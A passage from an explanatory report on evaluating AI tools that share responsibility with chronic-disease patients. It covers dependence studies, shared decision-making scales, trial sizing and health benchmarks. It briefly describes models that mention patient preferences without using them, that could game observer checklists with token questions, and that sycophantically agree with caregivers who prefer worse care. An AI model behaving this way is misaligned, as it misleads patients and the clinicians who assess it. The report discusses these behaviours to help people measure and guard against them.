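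A randomised experiment gives more direct evidence that help can weaken people's own efforts. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that gave the answer if asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used the assistant did worse on these and gave up more readily.

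The effect may not last, because the people who worked alone had more recent practice and losing a tool without warning is annoying. Working with fractions is also very different from managing diabetes. But if a tool works out every insulin dose for the bus driver and her phone breaks on a Sunday, she will have to work out the dose herself without recent practice, much like the people who lost their assistant.

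The findings on emotional support are mixed:

- *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and loneliness may lead people to use companions as well as result from it.
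- *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with the user with AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points more, but this benefit faded, and a month of use did not improve their psychological health.
- *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app called Flourish at several institutions, found benefits. It calls for longer studies to find out whether they last.
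- In *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026), people with chronic conditions who actively used Ash, a mental health AI, had skipped or delayed an average of 1.1 care activities for emotional reasons, compared with 1.6 among non-users. This was a single survey, and people who keep up with an app may also be better at keeping up with their care.

The worst results come from products meant for companionship, and Flourish had a different purpose, so we can't conclude that long use is harmful in general. But the month-long study suggests that a health tool developer who asks users how they feel after each chat could record steady approval from people whose health isn't improving.

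### A procedure for renegotiating

Lin and colleagues say it is an open question how a tool should negotiate its role over time. The procedure below is one possible answer, but a clinic would have to test it before relying on it. It begins with events that should prompt a review.

| Trigger | Sign | What happens at once | Who agrees to a lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse | Her depression score rises from 4 to 12 | The tool offers the last level of support that worked and tells the care manager | Patient and care manager |
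| New diagnosis | A test shows kidney disease | The tool stops proposing dose increases until a clinician has checked the plan | Patient and clinician |
| Fatigue | She says she is worn out, or drops tasks she used to do | The tool offers to drop optional tasks, such as the meal log | Patient |
| Regained skill | She keeps making the right decision before the tool gives its answer | Nothing, until she says she wants the task | Patient, and the clinician if the task affects treatment |
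| Change at home or work | The sister who helped her moves away | The tool asks which tasks no longer fit | Patient, and anyone who takes on a task |

Slow changes may never set off a trigger, so there should also be reviews on fixed dates, perhaps after two weeks, after three months and then every six months. At each review, the tool or the care manager asks:

- What has changed, and do you expect it to last?
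- Which task would you most like to hand over, and which would you like back?
- Who would take it on, and have they agreed?
- What should happen if you stop replying?
- When should we look at this again?

The answers go into a short record that the patient and the clinic can both see. It lists each task, who does it now, who agreed to that and when the arrangement ends. If the patient deletes information, the tool should tell her what it can no longer do. Without her depression scores, for example, it may not detect a relapse.

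The tool may propose a change in its own role but may not approve one. The patient can withdraw authority from the tool at any time. If that leaves a necessary task undone, the clinic has to hear about it the same day.

A patient who needs more help may be too tired to negotiate for it. When she is ill, the tool should therefore ask a single question, such as whether she would like to go back to the spring arrangement for two weeks, and can leave the full conversation for later.

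#### Reducing support

The tool should hand back one task at a time, so that if her blood sugar gets worse, everyone knows what changed. Suppose the task is to work out her next insulin dose from a fixed rule that her doctor has approved. Support could decrease in four steps:

1. The tool works out the dose and explains it, and she confirms.
2. She works out the dose, and then the tool shows its answer.
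3. She works out the dose, and the tool comments only if it gets a different answer.
4. She works alone, but goes back to step 2 for one week every three months.

From step 2 on, she practises before she gets the answer, whereas the people with the fraction assistant could skip the practice. The clinic also needs a rule for when to reduce her support. The table shows how likely two patients are to pass under three rules, assuming each decision is independent. One patient gets 80% of her decisions right and isn't ready for less support, while the other gets 95% right and is ready.

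| Rule for moving on | Patient who gets 80% right | Patient who gets 95% right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 right in a row | 17% | 66% |
| 14 right in a row | 4% | 49% |
| At least 19 right out of 20 | 7% | 74% |

Requiring 14 correct decisions in a row holds back half of the patients who are ready. Allowing one mistake in 20 is better, because it holds back nearly all of those who aren't ready and lets through about three-quarters of those who are. The 20 decisions should include some high and low readings, since the dose is easy to get right in a week when nothing changes. A mistake that could have caused serious harm should stop the reduction in support, whatever the patient's score. Alerts for dangerous readings, and for readings that stop arriving, stay on at every step.

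#### Restoring support

Getting help back should be much easier than giving it up. The patient shouldn't have to pass a test or explain herself, and she should return to the last step that worked instead of starting again. Restored support needs a review date too, or help meant for one bad month could become permanent. If she doesn't respond to the review, the support continues and the care manager phones her.

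Over a year, the bus driver's arrangement might change as follows.

| Month | What happens | New division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She starts insulin | The tool works out each dose and she confirms it |
| 3 | She has been checking the doses on paper and got 19 of the last 20 right, including after two low readings | She and her doctor agree that she will work out the dose before the tool shows its answer |
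| 7 | Her depression returns, and she says the arithmetic is one thing too many | The tool works out the doses again and drops the meal log; the care manager calls every week |
| 8 | She is still tired but enjoys cooking again | She takes back meal planning and leaves the doses to the tool |
| 11 | She learns that she has kidney disease, which can make insulin last longer in the body | Her doctor writes a new dosing rule with lower limits, and she agrees to it |
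| 12 | Her mood has recovered, and the tool offers to hand back the doses | She says no |

### When independence is the wrong goal

She relies on the tool as much in month 12 as she did at the start. A simple measure of emancipation would count that as failure, but Lin and colleagues wouldn't, because they reject the idea of a straight path to full independence and check only whether reliance falls "appropriately". But a developer who needs a number will be tempted to count prompts and treat any fall as progress. For a patient with worsening heart failure, fewer prompts could mean that she gets less support from the tool as she gets sicker.

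Arrieta Valero argues that people are autonomous only with the help of others, which is a reason to doubt that independence is the right ideal. On this view, the bus driver can leave the arithmetic to a tool without losing control of her life, and she may gain some control if she spends the time and energy on things she cares about more. Someone with an automated pump relies on it for hundreds of adjustments a day, and it would be absurd to ask her to practise making them herself. Many people who declined to join TASMIN-SR didn't want to change their own medication, and they were entitled to leave that to a doctor.

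Independence can also be a convenient goal for whoever pays for the support. A clinic that cuts its nurse calls can describe the cut as empowering patients, even when the patients didn't ask for fewer calls and have only lost a service.

But a company that earns a monthly fee has little reason to teach its users to manage without its product. The bus driver may also have refused in month 12 because she lost confidence after five months without practice, in which case the tool partly caused her preference. Her doctor can find out by suggesting that she try step 2 herself for a week before she decides. If she does well and still wants the tool to do it, there is no good reason to insist that she do it herself.

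She does need to be safe when the tool fails, so she should be able to recognise and treat low blood sugar, know from a written plan how much insulin to take, and have a number to call. She could practise this twice a year by managing for a day with the tool's advice off and its safety alerts on. Similarly, a pump wearer needs to know how to inject insulin by hand, even if she expects to do it rarely.

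## Checking whether responsibility is shared in practice

If the bus driver declines to take back responsibility for her insulin doses, the clinic's record will show that she made the decision. The entry won't show whether she understood the alternative, or whether she would have decided the same way if her doctor had asked differently. Researchers have tried for years to measure how far doctors share decisions, and their scales are the obvious place to start when judging arrangements that include an AI tool.

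### Three scales for a shared decision

| Scale | Who scores | What the scale covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTION-5 | A trained observer with a recording | Five things the clinician may do, each from 0 (no effort) to 4 (exemplary effort) | Total out of 20, converted to 0–100 |
| CollaboRATE | The patient | Three questions about the clinician's effort, each from 0 (none) to 9 (every effort) | Total out of 27, multiplied by 3.704 to give 0–100 |
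| SDM-Q-9 | The patient | Nine statements about the decision, each from 0 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree) | Total out of 45, converted to 0–100 |

OPTION-5 observers check whether the clinician points out that options exist, offers to help the patient think them over, explains them, asks what she prefers and uses her answer. In CollaboRATE's three questions, the patient rates how much effort the clinician made to help her understand her health issues, to listen to what matters most to her, and to include that in choosing what to do next. The SDM-Q-9 statements cover the steps of the decision, from "my doctor made clear that a decision needs to be made" to agreeing on how to proceed.

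Suppose the doctor mentions that other drugs exist (2 points), offers no help in weighing them (0), explains two of them (2), briefly asks which one the bus driver prefers (1) and prescribes with her answer in mind (2). The doctor scores 7 out of 20, or 35 on the 100-point scale. The bus driver liked him and answers the CollaboRATE questions with 8, 9 and 8, which converts to 93 out of 100.

Observers, doctors and patients often disagree about how well a decision was shared. *Shared decision-making performance of general practice residents* (Baghus, Giroldi and colleagues, 2024) compared their ratings of the same 98 consultations with 20 trainee family doctors in the Netherlands. Observers gave the trainees an average of 19 on OPTION-5. The trainees gave themselves 57 on a doctors' version of SDM-Q-9, and the patients gave them 73. The observers' and patients' scores correlated at only 0.21,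 so one accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the other.

### Why observers and patients disagree

Patients may not know what they missed. The trainees made almost no effort to help patients think over the options, and Baghus and colleagues suggest that some patients never realised their preferences mattered. A patient who hears about only one drug can't mark the doctor down for leaving out two others. Patients also want to be kind to their doctors. *Shared Decision Making*, a study of ear, nose and throat surgeons, found SDM-Q-9 scores so uniformly high that they couldn't be used to distinguish between surgeons. Some people hardly read the questions. In *Validity and reliability of the 9-item Shared Decision Making Questionnaire (SDM-Q-9)*, a Hungarian survey, 22% of respondents gave the same answer to all nine statements, usually a positive one.

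Observers can also misjudge how involved a patient was. In *Patients' and Observers' Perceptions of Involvement Differ*, Kasper, Heesen and colleagues (2011) studied 76 consultations about drugs for multiple sclerosis and found no correlation between patients' reports and observers' scores on an older, 12-item version of OPTION. Even items with the same content, such as whether the patient had a chance to ask questions, were unrelated. Kasper and colleagues point out that the older scale covered only the doctor's behaviour, so a doctor scored badly when a patient raised the options first. OPTION-5 partly corrects this by crediting doctors who support a patient's initiative, but its observers still see only the visit. If the bus driver spent the previous evening comparing drugs with an AI tool, a short, well-informed visit could get a low score.

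Patients' and observers' ratings don't always disagree. *Impact of a Decision Aid on Perceptions of Shared Decision‐Making* (Bengtsen, Rathleff and colleagues), a small study of shoulder pain, found that the two rose together, though CollaboRATE scores did not follow the pattern. It is safest to treat OPTION-5 as measuring whether the clinician gave the patient a chance to take part, and the patient scales as measuring whether the patient felt heard. An evaluation needs both kinds of scale, plus a few questions with checkable answers, such as "What else could you have chosen?"

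In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, some participants found a chatbot less believable because it offered them options, which their own doctors didn't do. This is a particular concern for developers who tune a tool on users' ratings, because ratings from such users would train it to stop offering options.

### What happens when clinicians get training

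Cochrane's *A review of activities to help healthcare professionals share decisions about care* (2018) covers 87 studies with 45,641 patients and 3,113 professionals. The activities included training for clinicians, reminders, leaflets and decision aids. The table shows the effects compared with usual care, in standard deviations.

| Who received the activity | Observers' ratings | Patients' ratings |
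|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.54 (−0.13 to 1.22) | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.48) |
| Professionals | 0.70 (0.21 to 1.19) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
| Both | 1.10 (0.42 to 1.79) | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.28) |

The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low or very low and concluded that nobody knows whether any of the activities work. The two columns come from different studies, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the second row should concern anyone who plans to install a tool and train the staff, because observers saw a large improvement after clinicians received training but patients noticed none. Perhaps the training taught clinicians to do the things that observers count. A language model could learn to do the same even more easily, by including the question "What matters most to you?" in every conversation without letting the answer affect which drug it recommends.

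### How much change in activation matters

A clinic may also hope that a tool will raise patients' scores on the Patient Activation Measure (PAM). Researchers running a trial have to specify in advance the smallest gain worth having, which they call the minimal important difference.

*The minimal clinically important difference for the patient activation measure* (Boland, Descallar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the smallest gain in Patient Activation Measure (PAM) score that matters to patients. It uses data from 228 people with chronic conditions in Sydney, most of whom needed an interpreter. They completed the PAM twice, six months apart, and said how much their knowledge, confidence and skill had changed. A gain of 4.7 points best separated those who reported at least moderate improvement from the rest. Other ways of comparing scores with patients' own views gave estimates from 4.0 to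 7.9 points. Boland and colleagues counted "slightly better" as no improvement because they suspected some patients said it out of politeness. Counting it that way probably raised the estimate.

The 4.7-point cut-off correctly identified 62% of the people who felt better and 66% of those who didn't. Guessing would get half of each group right, so the cut-off is a rough guide for planning a trial but a poor way to tell whether one patient, such as the bus driver, has improved.

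Suppose a trial should be able to detect an average difference of 5 points between patients with and without the tool. With a standard deviation of 14, the usual 5% significance level (which gives the 1.96 below) and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference (which gives the 0.84), the number of people needed in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 14² / 5² = 2 × 7.84 × 196 / 25 ≈ 123

A trial that needs 123 people per group has to recruit about 154 per group if one in five drops out. Before allowing for dropout, detecting a difference of 4 points takes about 192 people per group, while detecting 7.9 points takes about 49. Randomising whole clinics also requires more people, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. With 20 patients per clinic and 5% of the variation lying between clinics, the 123 per group rises to about 240.

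A comparison group is essential because PAM scores can change without any intervention. In *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Co‐Designed Self‐Management Programme*, a study of 30 people with kidney failure, the average score fell by only 1.4 points, but 44% of those who started at the highest level dropped to a lower one. Very high and very low scores are often due partly to chance, and they tend to be less extreme when people retake the questionnaire. A tool offered only to low scorers would therefore appear to raise activation even if it had no effect.

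### What AI benchmarks test

Developers mostly evaluate health AI with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians and released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it contains 5,000 conversations, most written by a language model. The model under test replies, and another model grades the reply against the physicians' criteria, such as whether the reply directs someone with an emergency to hospital.

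Among the successors, *HealthBench Professional* covers work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: advice on a patient's care, documentation and medical research. No patient takes part. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors on it, even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. Eleven leading models met between 40% and 52% of the criteria. Doctors who wrote their own answers to a sample of cases met 34%, but other doctors graded those answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Checklists like this probably favour long answers that mention everything, which a tired patient may not want.

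*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a working tool. The Amazon team had ten models talk with simulated patients in 1,200 scenarios, for up to 15 turns each. The models could book appointments, request refills and message a doctor. Pass rates for judging urgency ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. A typical failure was to carry out an administrative request without asking about symptoms. Some of the 102 grading criteria cover patients' preferences and shared decision-making.

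A panel of AI models did the grading. Its scores were within one point of clinicians' scores on a five-point scale in 79% to 93% of cases. Two people choosing scores at random would be that close 52% of the time, so the agreement is weaker than it sounds.

### Does any benchmark score a patient's preferences?

Several studies check whether responsibility is shared, in different ways. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), evaluators gave a consultation 1 out of 5 for shared decision-making if it presented a single plan. To score a 5, the AI had to ask about goals first, and the patient's values had to visibly shape the plan.

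The last requirement matters most, because models can mention a preference without using it. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models the same cases with different statements from the patient, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their advice moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale from 1 (most conservative treatment) to 5 (most aggressive). Without any stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 and two other models 2.0, so the choice of model made more difference than the patient's stated preferences. The pilot used only two cases, and the models rated the aggressiveness of their own advice. The method is simple enough to repeat on newer models. For the bus driver, a tester would change one sentence, "I drive for a living", and see whether the order of the drugs changes.

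A test that rewards a tool for following preferences can also reward it for agreeing to worse care. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), simulated caregivers firmly preferred a worse option, firmly preferred the best one, or had no preference. A model that always agrees would do well with caregivers who preferred the best option but harm patients whose caregivers preferred a worse one. A fair benchmark therefore needs cases where the tool should follow the patient's preference and cases where it should object.

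None of these benchmarks follows a task as it passes from the tool back to the patient. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, argues more broadly that health benchmarks treat models as sources of information and don't test continuous, personal support. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) similarly finds that tests of personal health tools concentrate on analysing data and leave out other stages of using the data.

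Two newer tests cover part of the gap. *CHI-Bench* (2026) includes a nurse care manager's work, from reading the chart and contacting the patient to writing a care plan, but it stops once the plan is written. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) simulates 20 patients over an average of 90 days each. It tests whether a tool remembers facts from up to 25 days earlier and withholds them from people who shouldn't have them. Both abilities are necessary for sharing responsibility over time, but a tool could have them and still make every decision itself.

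### What one conversation can't show

Errors that are rare in any single conversation add up over time. If a tool handles 98% of weekly check-ins well and its errors are independent, it has a 35% chance (0.98⁵²) of going a year without a mistake. A single conversation also can't show whether a nurse answered an alert, whether the tool stopped suggesting evening walks after a patient objected, or whether the patient can still work out a dose in month ten.

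Paying people to read a year of conversations is expensive, so developers will want a model to do it. Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting is not enough*, using 21 recorded discussions between surgeons and the families of children who might need spinal surgery. Two people labelled 12 kinds of shared decision-making behaviour, and their agreement averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model working from written instructions scored 0.14 against the human labels, and 0.10 for spotting patients' preferences and values. A small model trained on labelled examples scored 0.23.

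The language model was fairly small and ran on the hospital's own computers, and a current leading model might do much better. Anyone using a language model to grade a tool should first have people label a few dozen of the same conversations and check that the model's labels match theirs.

### Evaluating a tool over a year

A clinic could test whether the bus driver's tool shares responsibility well by randomly assigning about 310 patients to the tool or to usual care for 12 months. That is enough patients to detect a 5-point difference in PAM scores. The clinic could use Lin and colleagues' checks to decide what else to look for, but it would have to turn them into things it can count.

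| Measure | What to record | What a good-looking result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Who proposed each one, who decided, and which options the patient saw | She taps "accept" without reading |
| Overrides | Each suggestion that she or a clinician rejected, and why | Few overrides because everyone trusts the tool blindly |
| Missed escalations | Problems the tool should have passed on | None found because nobody looked |
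| False escalations | Alerts that needed no action, judged on what was known at the time | Fewer false alarms because the tool also ignores real ones |
| Performance without the tool | Her decisions during a planned break | She prepared for the break, or nothing difficult happened |
| Clinician workload | Minutes spent by all staff, including on correcting the tool | The work has moved to patients and relatives |
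| Income and literacy | Every result above, separately for each group | The patients who struggled have left |
| Engagement | Days of use and length of sessions | She is frightened or can't manage alone |

The evaluation should also include patients' own ratings. In *Real world telehealth delivery of an evidence based self-management education program*, people with epilepsy used CollaboRATE to rate a coach over a whole programme, so the measure can cover more than a single visit. SDM-Q-9 works better for one decision. In *Perceived Shared Decision Making during Maintenance Hemodialysis*, researchers asked dialysis patients to name a decision from the past 15 days and answer about that decision alone. The clinic could do the same after three, six and 12 months, and compare each answer with the log. If the log shows that the tool proposed a dose and the patient accepted it, but she believes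 her doctor chose it, the arrangement isn't clear to her.

The log for March might show that the tool proposed 31 doses and the bus driver accepted 30, typically within two seconds. She formally made every decision, but she may not have checked the suggestions. The clinic can test whether she does by giving her a practice session with invented readings in which some of the suggested doses are wrong.

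The override rate, or the share of suggestions a patient rejects, is not enough to show whether responsibility is shared. Two patients might each receive 200 suggestions, ten of them wrong, and each reject 12, an override rate of 6%. If one rejects nine of the wrong suggestions and the other rejects one, the first has followed one wrong suggestion and the second has followed nine. Clinicians therefore need to judge a sample of accepted and rejected suggestions without knowing which ones the patient accepted.

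Clinicians see the tool's false alarms in the clinic's inbox but not the problems it failed to escalate, so they should review every emergency admission and a random sample of the conversations that the tool handled alone. If they read 300 of 10,000 such conversations and find no missed problem, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 missed problems. They should also phone some of these patients, since the transcript may be incomplete.

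After six and 12 months, patients could take a planned two-week break from the tool's advice, with safety alerts on and a nurse on call. To show whether the tool helps or hinders learning, their results need to be compared with those of patients who work out their own doses all year. Suppose that tool users chose the right dose 50% of the time at the start of the year and 70% during the last break, while the comparison group went from 50% to 85%. The tool would have held its users back, even though they improved. A patient who has chosen to leave the arithmetic to the tool only needs to show that she can manage safely without it.

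The clinic should record patients' time along with its own. If a tool saves nurses ten hours a month but takes 100 patients an extra 20 minutes each, it adds about 33 hours of work for patients to save ten for nurses.

A trial's main result should cover everyone assigned to the tool, whether or not they opened it. Developers like to report results for people who used the product. The kidney trial *The effects of a digital health intervention on patient activation* found no significant difference in PAM scores between everyone offered the program and everyone in the control group. When the researchers counted only those in the program group who had registered and logged in, the program appeared to raise scores by 3.6 points. But those patients may have been more capable or motivated to begin with, and the control group still included its less motivated members.

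Use over time is just as ambiguous. If the bus driver goes from opening the tool five times a day to once, she may have learned to manage or given up. If she keeps opening it five times a day, she may have come to depend on it. Her results during the break and her own explanation help distinguish these possibilities.

Average results can improve while the patients with the greatest need, such as those with low income or literacy, gain nothing. If 200 better-off patients lower their HbA1c by 0.6 points and 100 poorer patients don't lower it at all, the average fall is still 0.4. Detecting a 5-point difference in PAM score gains between two groups of equal size takes nearly 1,000 patients before allowing for dropout, about four times as many as detecting an overall effect of the same size. A single clinic can't recruit that many, so several would have to record income and literacy in the same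 way and combine their results.
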